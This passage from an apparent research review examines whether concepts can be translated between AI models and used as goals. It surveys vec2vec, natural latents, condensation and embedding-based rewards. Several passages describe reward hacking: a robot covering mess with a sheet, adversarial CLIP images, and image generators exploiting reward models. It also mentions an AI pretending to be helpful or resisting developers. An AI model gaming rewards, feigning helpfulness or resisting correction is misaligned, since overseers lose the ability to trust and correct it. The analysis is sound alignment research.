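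The results were less reliable outside these conditions. For translation from the model GTR to the model E5, the rate fell from 84 percent on ordinary texts to 53 percent on tweets and 1 percent on medical records. For translation to and from CLIP, whose training included images, it ranged from 0 to 72 percent. In one test, the rate was 81 percent when the data for one model was cut to 50,000 embeddings and 1 percent when it was cut to 10,000. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same translation task. Koepke and colleagues object that researchers often cite such results as evidence of convergence even though the results come from restricted settings, such as matching 100 classes of pictures.

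Whoever writes a specification can usually run the same texts through both models, so they have little reason to do without paired embeddings. Vec2vec is significant because it shows how much structure two text models can share.

### Matching items, boundaries and uses

Researchers often report the average cosine between a translated embedding and the correct one, which can be misleading. If two items are at (10, 1) and (10, −1) in the new model, a translator that always outputs (10, 0) has a cosine of 0.995 with both but does not distinguish them. Similarly, translations from TESSERA version 1.1 to version 2 had an average cosine of 0.962, but the correct place was the closest match only 28 percent of the time.

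A translation between models can retrieve the right items and still change which ones count as instances of a concept. Suppose three items have readings of 0, 0.45 and 0.7 on a concept, and anything above 0.5 counts as an instance. A translation that adds 0.1 to each reading gives 0.1, 0.55 and 0.8. Each result is still closest to the correct item's original reading, but the second item now counts as an instance.

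In Jha and colleagues' data, translation between two related models, GTE and Stella, matched practically every medical record correctly but lost information about the patients' diseases. At least one of the ten disease descriptions closest to a record applied to the patient for 68 percent of the translated records, compared with 96 percent for Stella's own embeddings. The opposite happened with tweets. Translation from GTR to E5 matched only about half of them, but the translated embeddings were almost as good for guessing topics as E5's own (30 and 31 percent). For a specification, a concept's boundary matters more than matching individual items, so the test should use labelled examples close to that boundary. High cosines would not be a substitute, since the TESSERA study found that they did not predict how accurate classifiers were on translated embeddings.

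A translated concept could have the right boundary but play a different part in the new model's reasoning. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer a problem correctly. The average similarity (CKA) between models fell from 0.875 before that point to 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that models read a problem in similar ways but solve it differently, except where few methods lead to the right answer.

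They also trained probes on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then applied them to another model. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, but always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so little information carried over. Removing that information from the activations changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers, depending on the problems used. A concept such as harm might influence answers more than correctness does. Testing this would require adding and removing the concept's translated vector in the new model, as in the steering experiments, and comparing the effects with those in the old model.

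## When can one agent's concepts be translated into another's with a guarantee?

The translations between models described so far are supported only by tests, which cannot guarantee that they will work on new kinds of input. Some researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which a translation must exist.

Translation is hard to guarantee because two agents can make the same predictions using different concepts. Suppose two small patches of a photograph show parts of one bicycle frame, which is red or blue with equal probability. Each patch also has an even chance of showing a speck of dirt, whatever the other patch shows. Two agents, Alice and Bob, model the patches with different latent variables, which are hidden quantities that an agent postulates to explain what it observes. Alice's variable is the colour of the frame. Bob's has four values, one for each combination of the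 colour and whether the first patch has dirt on it. Both agents assign the same probability to every pair of patches, so no observation of the patches could favour one agent's model over the other's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) connects this problem with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that models with the same predictions can have very different internal structures.

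In this example, one can translate Bob's variable into Alice's by ignoring the dirt, but not the reverse.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that minds differ less in their concepts than this freedom would allow. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, a short summary of a part of the world can hold all the information about it that matters far away, people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries, and a wide variety of learning systems come to use roughly the same ones. A gear, for example, consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. A robot that repaired gearboxes would probably keep track of that angle too.

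The hypothesis limits the set of available concepts, which Wentworth expects to be roughly discrete. The set would include a concept of a tree but not endless, almost identical alternatives, which would help explain how children learn a word from a handful of examples. A mind need not have every concept in the set. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, though they would learn one quickly after a snowfall.

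The hypothesis also does not imply that machines will share human values, since an agent could have exactly the human concept of a person without caring about people. Wentworth applies the hypothesis mainly to the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, and is less certain that the values themselves are natural abstractions.

### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents are a mathematical version of this idea. Wentworth and Lorell start with two agents and two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the two patches. The agents must assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ together, though they may disagree about anything else. Each agent's latent variable Λ must also account for the whole connection between the observations:

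P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition, called mediation, means that once you know Λ, seeing X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. The colour of the frame mediates between the patches because once you know it, only the dirt remains uncertain, and the dirt on one patch is unrelated to the dirt on the other. Bob's more detailed variable also mediates between them.

A variable is redundant if each observation is enough to determine it:

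Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour is redundant because either patch alone shows it, but Bob's variable is not, because the second patch does not show whether the first has dirt on it. A variable that is both a mediator and redundant is called a natural latent.

Temperature is the standard example from physics. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any moderately large portion gives nearly the same temperature, which makes temperature redundant. Collisions scramble the details of how molecules move, so two portions far enough apart have practically nothing in common except temperature, which therefore mediates between them. Both conditions hold only approximately, and they would fail if someone had just opened a valve on one side.

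### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if M mediates between two observations and R is redundant, then M determines R. Suppose instead that the frame could still be red or blue, with equal probability, once M is known. The patches are independent given M, so they would show different colours half the time. But redundancy requires them always to agree, so M must determine the colour. More generally, R must be independent of itself given M, which is possible only if R is constant once M is known.

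A natural latent contains the least information a mediator can have, because every other mediator determines it. It also contains the most information a redundant variable can have, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. If hers is a natural latent, the theorem ensures this. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his mediator, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. The natural latents are therefore exactly the mediators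 with guaranteed translation.

The converse allows Bob to use any mediator, however inefficient. If Alice knew more about Bob, for instance that his memory is small, a guarantee might extend to other variables. A single concept can have the guarantee without being a mediator. If the patches also shared a level of brightness, colour would no longer account for their whole connection, but it would still be redundant, so any mediator Bob used would determine it. Redundancy is therefore the condition that matters for a single concept such as "wheel" or "harm".

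### Two batches of coin flips

Observations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with errors measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. For two observations the bound can be written as

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

Here H(R | M) is the average uncertainty about R once M is known, and I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the dependence that remains between the observations X₁ and X₂ given M. All three terms on the right are zero in the exact case.

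In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The mediator M is the bias, and R is the median of the first batch, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often. Given the bias, all the flips are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second nearly determines it. For example, if the second batch contains 700 heads, the first almost certainly had more heads than tails too.

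Real doubt about the majority remains only if the bias is close to ½. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful range covers about 6 percent of the possible biases. Within that range the uncertainty is about one bit, which gives an estimate of roughly 0.06 bits overall. The exact figure is 0.058. Wentworth and Lorell count this error once for each batch and conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch's error is zero, keeping the two terms separate tightens the bound to 0.058 bits.

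The majority is not a natural latent because it does not mediate between the batches. Even if we know that both batches had more heads than tails, seeing 900 heads in one makes about 900 in the other more likely. The bias is a better candidate because it mediates exactly and both batches give similar estimates of it, though these are not precise enough to distinguish 0.701 from 0.702.

### How far the guarantee reaches

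A natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each observation alone determines with certainty, and the observations must be independent given that quantity. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90 percent of days. Only a constant can be determined with certainty from each report alone, and a constant cannot explain why the reports usually agree. One could take the first station's report as an approximate natural latent, but someone who knew only the second report would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, almost half of the 1 bit they started with.

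The agents must also divide their observations in the same way. In the bicycle example, one could describe the same photograph by its colour (Y₁) and its pattern of dirt (Y₂). These are independent, so the only natural latent between them is a constant, whereas colour was a natural latent between two patches. Wentworth answers that physics favours a division into local regions of space and time, because causes act locally. This is plausible for patches of a picture, but it is less clear that every reasonable description is local. Physicists also describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, and these quantities mix information from all the particles.

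Redundancy can be a hard condition to meet for a concept like harm. Let X₁ be a person's medical records, which reveal a broken leg but not a fraud, and X₂ their bank statements, which may reveal the fraud but not the leg. Neither determines whether the person was harmed, so the theorem does not guarantee a translation. One might still exist, or other observations, such as two witnesses' accounts of the same event, might come closer to meeting the condition.

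Even where the guarantee holds, it only ensures that a translation function exists. If Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form, Alice's variable would be a function of Bob's, but she might never be able to compute it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### From variables to embeddings

The theorem is about variables in a probabilistic model, but a trained network has weights and activations, not labelled variables. To apply the theorem to a network, someone would have to show that its predictions about the chosen observations match a person's, that some embedding mediates between those observations, and that each observation determines the person's concept. Mediation is probably the hardest to show. If X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of a novel, an embedding that omits a minor character's name does not mediate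 exactly between them, because the name appears in both.

A concept can also be a function of an embedding without being a direction in it. Suppose a network has two activations, each 0 or 1, and represents "hot" by making them equal. The embedding determines whether the input is hot, but no linear probe can detect this, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) mean hot while (0, 1) and (1, 0) mean cold. There are reasons to expect simpler encodings in language models. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues analysed a model in which latent concepts generate text, and showed that next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent together promote linear representations of those concepts. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2, but did not test whether the concepts are natural latents.

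The evidence from trained networks is mostly indirect. Wentworth and Lorell cite the interpretable features that sparse autoencoders find, the success of merging networks, and the similarity between different models' embeddings, which is less extensive than it first appeared. None of these is a measurement of mediation or redundancy. Wentworth's early experiments tested the related idea that only a little of the information about a region matters far away. In simulated networks of random variables, two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. This supports the expectation of short summaries, but it could not show whether the summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. Wentworth also used the same idea in simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

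### Maps between ontologies

An older approach is to find the best available translation, even if it is imperfect. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to model the world. If the agent's goal refers to atoms and the new model has no clearly defined atoms, the goal loses its meaning unless someone can translate it into the new concepts.

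De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four cells, then discovers that there are five. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A map φ converts each cell of the new model into probabilities for the cells of the old one, and a second map ψ goes the other way. De Blanc chose both so that each model could simulate the other as accurately as possible. For the matrix T that gives the effect of a step, this means

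T_new ≈ ψ T_old φ

Taking a step in the new model should have about the same outcome as translating the cell into the old model, taking the step there and translating the result back. The predicted sensor readings should also match.

A program that made small improvements from random starting points found several solutions. In the best of ten runs, φ mapped each end of the new model to the corresponding end of the old one, so a goal of standing at the right end kept its intended meaning. It mapped the new second cell to the old second cell, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle cell to each of these with a probability of about one half. Translating an inner cell of the old model into the new one and back recovered the original cell with a probability of about 0.85. For the new middle cell, translating into the old model and back had a probability of only 0.28 of recovering it,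 because the old model has no middle cell.

Unlike natural latents, this method always returns a map, even between models that have little in common, so one has to check how large the remaining mismatch is. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and requires too much computation for large ones. It also relies on the agent keeping the same sensors and actions, which provide a fixed basis for comparing the two models.

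Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, require the translation to be linear and belief-compatible, meaning that it works for a person's beliefs, including mistaken ones, as well as for facts. They describe a course of events by the strengths of its features. Suppose an AI counts dogs and cats separately, while a person counts only pets. The matrix Ψ = (1 1) translates the AI's counts into the person's by adding them, so two dogs and a cat, written (2, 1), become three pets. If one dog is hidden behind a sofa, the person believes there are two pets. The AI's model of what the person believes must then be (1, 1), which Ψ correctly translates into two pets.

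They prove that if such a translation exists, the AI's model can represent every way the person might value the features, together with the feedback the person would give. In one of their examples, a person judges whether a robot hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid and does not care if the scene is rotated or mirrored, so the translation merges the grid's sixteen states into three kinds. For language models, they tentatively suggest that something like a sparse autoencoder could provide the translation, since it maps activations linearly to features that people can interpret. Their theorem assumes that a linear translation exists. The theorem about natural latents gives a reason to expect that some translation exists, though it may not be linear.

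### Condensation

Natural latents treat the information shared between observations as a single variable, while Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, divides it into parts. According to *Elementary Condensation* (2026), the theory's main claim is roughly that data have a right set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on those concepts.

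The review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to make the fetched pile as light as possible for any set of questions. For example, a notebook on differential equations could be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the notebooks on those subjects do not have to repeat its contents.

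For the bicycle patches, the best arrangement has one notebook for the colour, tagged with both patches, and one for the dirt on each patch, with one bit in each notebook. A question about one patch then requires two bits and a question about both requires three, the fewest possible in each case. A single notebook for everything would require three bits even for a question about one patch. One notebook per patch would require four bits for a question about both, because each would record the colour. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if it achieves the minimum for every set of questions. If two arrangements are perfect, each notebook in one, together with the more general notebooks above it, determines its counterpart in the other.

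*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) proves that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. The colour notebook is the natural latent of the two patches, and the dirt notebooks hold the remaining information. The paper also applies the theory to 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. A model with separate variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape scored much better than one that predicted each point from all the earlier ones. Perfect condensation also requires redundancy, meaning that each shared variable must be computable from any one observation it helps to explain. The first model's score was not perfect because a single point shows only roughly where its cluster's centre is.

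According to the review, a good condensation does not always exist, even approximately, and the theory of condensation does not account for how much computation is needed. The review suggests treating a network's activations as the data to condense, but this is still a proposal. Condensation also takes the list of questions as given, so agents who want to know different things may arrive at different concepts.

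### Concepts that depend on culture or purpose

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis point out that people already differ in this way, even though human brains are much more like each other than like computers. In one traditional method of Pacific navigation, sailors imagine a third island, besides the two they are travelling between, and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the sailors found charts drawn from above hard to understand.

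The reply is that purposes and tools influence which concepts people choose, while the environment determines which are available. Natural latents make this more precise. If both methods fully account for the connection between the stars a crew sees now and the coast it sees later, then any quantity that can be computed from the stars alone, and also from the coast alone, must be computable from either method's variables. Finding the translation may still take a long time, as the anthropologists' difficulties show.

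Legal concepts are harder to defend. American law once held that landowners owned all the space above their land, until aeroplanes made this impractical and the law changed. Wentworth regards such changes as corrections to a poor definition of a concept that stayed the same. But before aeroplanes, the way people used "ownership" didn't settle whether someone could fly over a farm, so it is hard to say which concept the old definition was failing to describe.

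Justice raises a related problem, because what people call just may depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. An agent that studied only physics would be unlikely to discover those instincts. One answer is that influential concepts become natural through use. Courts, contracts and newspapers reflect a society's idea of justice, so an agent needs some version of that idea to predict them. However, the agent would learn that society's concept, and could learn a different one from another society's courts.

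Others doubt that concepts are discrete. The best limited set of colours for reproducing a picture changes gradually with the picture and with what the viewer cares about, and concepts might vary in the same way. Wentworth compares concepts to clusters. Different algorithms may place the edges of clusters slightly differently, but they usually find one of a few groupings. Even if that is right, slight differences at the edges could matter to a specification. A weaker version of the hypothesis, without uniqueness, is that a capable system will have the human concepts somewhere among its own. People would then have to find the right ones and test them.

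Numbers are a puzzle for the theory, though they seem as natural as any concept. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on a floor, no one can tell from just one of them that there are three things, so "three" is not redundant across the objects. It is redundant across two photographs of the whole floor, since anyone can count the objects in either. Whether "three" is natural under the theory therefore depends on whether someone chooses the objects or the photographs as the observations.

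## Could an AI be given a goal by pointing at one of its embeddings?

A specification uses a concept to judge what a system does. A more demanding use is to make the concept an AI's goal, so that the AI looks for actions that bring about as much of it as possible. Suppose a capable AI has learned the concept of human flourishing from texts and films. Its developers would not have to define flourishing if they could find the AI's representation of it and make the AI pursue what that representation stands for.

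### Redirecting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has an internal concept of a suitable target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). It also assumes that the AI has developed a general-purpose search process, a part that takes a goal and works out how to achieve it. A route planner has such a process, since it uses the same procedure to find a way to any destination someone enters. Developers would find the concept and the search process, then set the concept as the search's goal.

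If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its developers meant to train into it. Developers would still have to choose the right goal and express it, which Wentworth expects to be more like writing a sentence in the AI's own concepts than picking one from a list. They would probably also have to repeat the redirection during training, before a half-formed search began to pursue something else. Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, but recommends it as a baseline because it removes one hard part of the problem completely.

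To use a concept's vector as the goal of a search over plans, someone has to decide how the vector scores a plan. This is because a concept such as "the moon" is neither a plan nor an outcome, unlike a destination, which a route planner can aim for. A plan could be scored, for example, by how strongly its predicted results activate the vector.

### Attaching value to a concept

Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, proposed one such rule in 2023 for a hypothetical AI whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's. One part of the AI models the world, and another gives each thought a value, which determines how attractive a plan is. Developers would find the activations for "human flourishing", give them a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. Byrnes compares this to what happens when someone's hero declares that the moon is wonderful. Everything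 connected with the moon becomes attractive to that person, from trading cards to space travel, and the thought of a villain blowing it up becomes repellent.

In a simple version, the value of a plan is the sum of the values of the concepts it involves, each weighted by how strongly the plan activates it. If flourishing is worth 10 and everything else 0, charging the battery is worth 0, but charging it in order to build a clinic is worth 6 if that plan activates "flourishing" at a strength of 0.6. An AI that could foresee everything would need to value only flourishing. A real AI would probably also need to value useful habits such as charging, and might pursue them in ways that reduce flourishing.

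Byrnes called the plan mediocre and could not predict what such an AI would do. Developers would also have to intervene after the AI understands flourishing but before it can resist them. Byrnes preferred flourishing to "I am being helpful and corrigible" as the target concept, partly because the activations for flourishing are easier to identify. To find the activations for sincere helpfulness, developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour could look the same if it were pretending. By the time of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes had become more pessimistic about the approach.

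### Words, judgments and trees

Developers might find the activations by showing the AI videos and recording what happens when someone says "human flourishing", but those activations could just as well represent a person saying the words. Byrnes suggests studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to, much as in the tests of faithfulness described earlier. Developers should be able to detect this particular mistake fairly easily, because they can describe people flourishing without using the words, or use the words where nobody is flourishing. The AI must also learn that videos are not the real world, which Byrnes thinks might require some training in a robot body.

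Leo Gao's *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) describes a mistake that is harder to detect, which is confusing what people judge to be a tree with what is actually a tree. People make this judgment by a procedure that a good fake can fool. Learning the procedure helps a model predict human text, because people who see a convincing fake will write about it as a tree. Learning what is actually a tree helps less. Gao tentatively defines an actual tree as what people would call a tree after improving their understanding in ways they endorse, such as studying biology. An AI that pursued the first concept might accept papier-mâché trees. Asking it in words for "actual trees" would not help, because it would have to interpret those words too.

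One commenter replied that a model that earned people's approval for cutting down trees would have to learn how human concepts correspond to real things. Gao answered that a papier-mâché replacement could fool the people giving approval. Gao sees more hope in the possibility that the AI needs the concept of an actual tree for its own predictions. Some texts also describe people discovering such mistakes, and a model has to represent a fake tree as a fake to predict what a botanist writes after cutting into it. The objection is therefore strongest for errors that nobody discovers, and a very capable AI might be good at producing those. Gao agreed that the ordinary human concept might be good enough for an AI that only helped people build a successor and did not optimise very hard.

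### Vague cases and further reasoning

A concept can be clear in ordinary cases but vague in the ones that matter. Helping someone usually makes them happier and also respects what they care about. But in an example Byrnes gives, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith may make them happier without respecting what they care about. New technology could produce much stranger cases.

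People who meet such a case can think about it further. Byrnes argues that "human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they therefore consider it from different angles and consult their moral reactions each time. The concept seems to extend well to new cases because people do new moral reasoning when they apply it. A fixed detector can only measure how well the case matches a pattern. Suppose its reading is the average of a score for health and a score for freedom, and a drug makes everyone perfectly healthy but unable to disobey orders. Health scores 1 and freedom scores 0, so the reading is 0.5, and nothing in the detector can determine whether averaging was the right way to combine them.

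A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, and that people also learn much of their morality from culture. Byrnes conceded that this part of his argument might be somewhat wrong and that present language models are basically fine, but he expects later systems to depend less on imitating people. The commenter's point is good, but it changes the proposal, because the whole network does the reasoning. A goal of doing what the model judges good after reflection would no longer be set by pointing at an embedding.

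One could also look for a goal without vague cases, but Byrnes knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future an AI could bring about, be safe to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful against other, dangerous AIs.

### Is there a search to redirect?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people care about will contain the required kind of search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and most of its skill would lie in coming up with those plans. If the final comparison were redirected to a new goal, the network would still be choosing among plans made for a different one.

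Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with shortcuts for judging who is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, one can estimate the remaining distance to any destination in a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line. People also take on very different tasks. Wentworth's examples from a colleague included resolving neighbours' complaints at a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. A search may also call itself to solve smaller problems. Developers would redirect only the outermost call, so the AI could still set its own subgoals.

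Shah accepted that a system could work like this but expected real ones to be more specialised. The disagreement is about how future systems will work, and neither side offered measurements. Wentworth added that a system without a general search might be less dangerous.

### What happens when the AI learns more?

Even a well-chosen concept may change later. Byrnes considers a motivation built on learned concepts unstable, since a concept is a bundle of associations that new knowledge can separate. The AI might then form a new preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones to which it attaches no value, and become indifferent to what its developers wanted it to care about.

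One reply is that an AI that valued flourishing would not choose to change its goal. Someone who loves the moon would not arrange to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because that would do nothing for the real moon, which is what they currently value. This is a reason to expect the AI to avoid deliberate changes, but learning can also alter a concept unintentionally.

Freezing the vector would not help if the rest of the network kept learning, because the vector's meaning could still change, as the meaning of stored embeddings can when a model is retrained. Byrnes also points out that natural abstractions may not solve the problem. To judge a new technology, an AI has to evaluate a world where people already use it, and that world's natural concepts may differ from today's.

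### Classifying and optimising

A detector that works well as a classifier may still fail as a goal, because an AI with a goal looks for the cases that score highest, and may create them, instead of only labeling the cases it is given.

Suppose a cleaning robot's goal is to get a high score from a detector of tidy rooms. Of 1,000 ordinary pictures, 500 show tidy rooms and score 0.75, 490 show untidy rooms and score 0.25, and 10 show untidy rooms with a sheet over the mess and score 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector classifies 99 percent of the pictures correctly, and 98 percent of the rooms it accepts are tidy. But the 10 highest-scoring pictures all show a sheet over a mess.

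The problem gets worse as the robot considers more plans. If each plan has an independent 1 percent chance of ending with a sheet over the mess, the chance that at least one of n plans does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10 percent for 10 plans, 63 percent for 100 and more than 99.9 percent for 1,000.

This outcome depends on how high the detector's errors score, which its accuracy doesn't measure. If the ten misclassified pictures had scored 0.6, the accuracy would still be 99 percent, but the highest-scoring pictures would show tidy rooms. Tests on ordinary pictures are also a poor guide to the errors a search could create.

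*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) demonstrates such errors in CLIP. It used three methods to search for single images with a high cosine similarity to the names of 25 classes at once. For almost every class, images from two of the methods scored higher than all the real photographs of that class in a standard test set, and some were unrecognisable to people. The images also scored high for related classes the search had not targeted.

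### Embeddings as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is difficult for a task such as kneeling. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) instead set the reward to the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the current image and of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

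They also used a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", to filter out irrelevant parts of the image. Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the neutral sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let p be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²

For α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine, because |s − g|² = 2 − 2 cos(s, g). For α = 1, only the embedding's position along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot" counts, so a change in the floor's colour has no effect if it moves the embedding at right angles to that line. Most values of α in between worked better than either extreme.

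A simulated humanoid succeeded in every trial at five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64 percent of trials, and never at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. A trial counted as a success if a person judged that the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures to CLIP's limitations, such as poor spatial reasoning, and found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards.

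In five of the tasks, the version of the robot with the highest CLIP reward really performed the task. The highest-scoring behavior is therefore not always a false positive. But the robot could change the picture only by moving its body, which gave it few ways to produce a misleading image.

Tasks with several steps went worse. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games, rewarding them according to how similar the embeddings of their behaviour were to those of the instructions. These agents often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" may have similar embeddings because they share most of their words, although the results differ greatly. The reward models also gave high scores when the researchers reversed a recording, negated the instruction, swapped the order of two steps or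 cut one out. An agent told to turn off a machine before maintaining it could thus earn a reward for maintaining it first.

Huang and colleagues argue that such false positives are more harmful than missed successes. They prove that overestimates can increase an upper bound on how far an agent falls short of the best behaviour, while missed successes leave the bound unchanged. In an experiment with artificial errors, false positives reduced the agents' scores more than missed successes did.

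Their remedy includes a yes-or-no reward. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes another version, which converts CLIP similarities into probabilities for a list of possible goals and gives a reward of 1 if the intended goal's probability exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the cleaning robot would get the same reward for all 510 accepted pictures, so choosing among them at random would give a tidy room 98 percent of the time. That would no longer hold if covering a mess were quicker than tidying up and the robot tended to choose quick solutions.

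A more cautious use is to combine the embedding with a conventional reward. *Reward-Zero* (2026) added CLIP similarity to hand-written rewards for robot tasks, which sped up learning and improved success rates. Because the hand-written rewards were still present, these results do not show that the embedding could serve as the goal alone. In a separate test of whether the score rose as a task progressed, embedding similarity was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that captioned the images first. Comparing embeddings took about 5 milliseconds per image, while captioning took 2 seconds.

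### Exploitation in image generators

An image generator can change every part of a picture, so it has more ways to exploit a reward. Developers often train generators using scores from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving an imperfect score while getting worse at the true objective. Each reward usually covers only part of what makes a picture good, so a generator can raise the score while making other parts of the picture's quality worse.

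*DiT-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model built on the internal representations of an image generator. During training on this reward, the score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. But the pictures eventually deteriorated, both with this reward and with the comparison reward. Faces and objects became rigid and faced the viewer, invented details accumulated, and the pictures followed the prompts less closely.

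In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator trained on a different reward model added a person who wasn't in the prompt and still got a high score. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that stopping training early can prevent the collapse but does not remove its causes.

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the objective as the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new distribution of pictures, p, has moved from the original one, p_ref (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best distribution for this objective is

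p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward of picture x. If the 1,000 room pictures represent what the robot originally produced, the formula gives these results:

| β | Tidy | Sheet over the mess | Visibly untidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% |

A moderate penalty helps, but the right strength depends on errors the developers may not know about. Byrnes objects that such penalties keep behaviour close to the familiar, but a powerful AI would need to carry out plans unlike any it had seen before.

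### Goals stated in mathematics

The research group Orthogonal rejects goals that depend on learned concepts. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that an AI's concepts break and change as it learns, so a goal should consist entirely of mathematics. The goal should lead an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power to take desirable actions. Goals based on learned concepts may work only up to some level of capability, whereas Orthogonal wants a goal that works at every level above a certain point.

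Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* describes the group's candidate goal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). Someone stores a distinctive question file on a computer, and people later produce an answer file. The mathematical goal refers to what the answer would have been if the question file had instead asked for a good way to score actions. The AI tries to choose the action that this answer scores highest.

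The formula expresses this without words such as "computer" by ranging over possible universes and pairs of programs. One program in each pair finds the file in a state of the world, and the other replaces its contents. Simpler and faster programs count for more. The answer also includes a cryptographic signature that the AI should be unable to compute.

Orthogonal has to explain how the formula picks out the right thing in the world. The group argues that a file is easier to pick out than a diamond because it can contain a pattern that almost certainly occurs nowhere else by chance. Two independent files of 1,000 random bits match with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But deliberate copies still match, so Leake and Persson add a rule intended to exclude files that an attacker creates. The formula also assumes a range of possible physical laws and a measure of simplicity. If these assumptions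 are wrong, the formula could be precise but refer to the wrong file, or to none.

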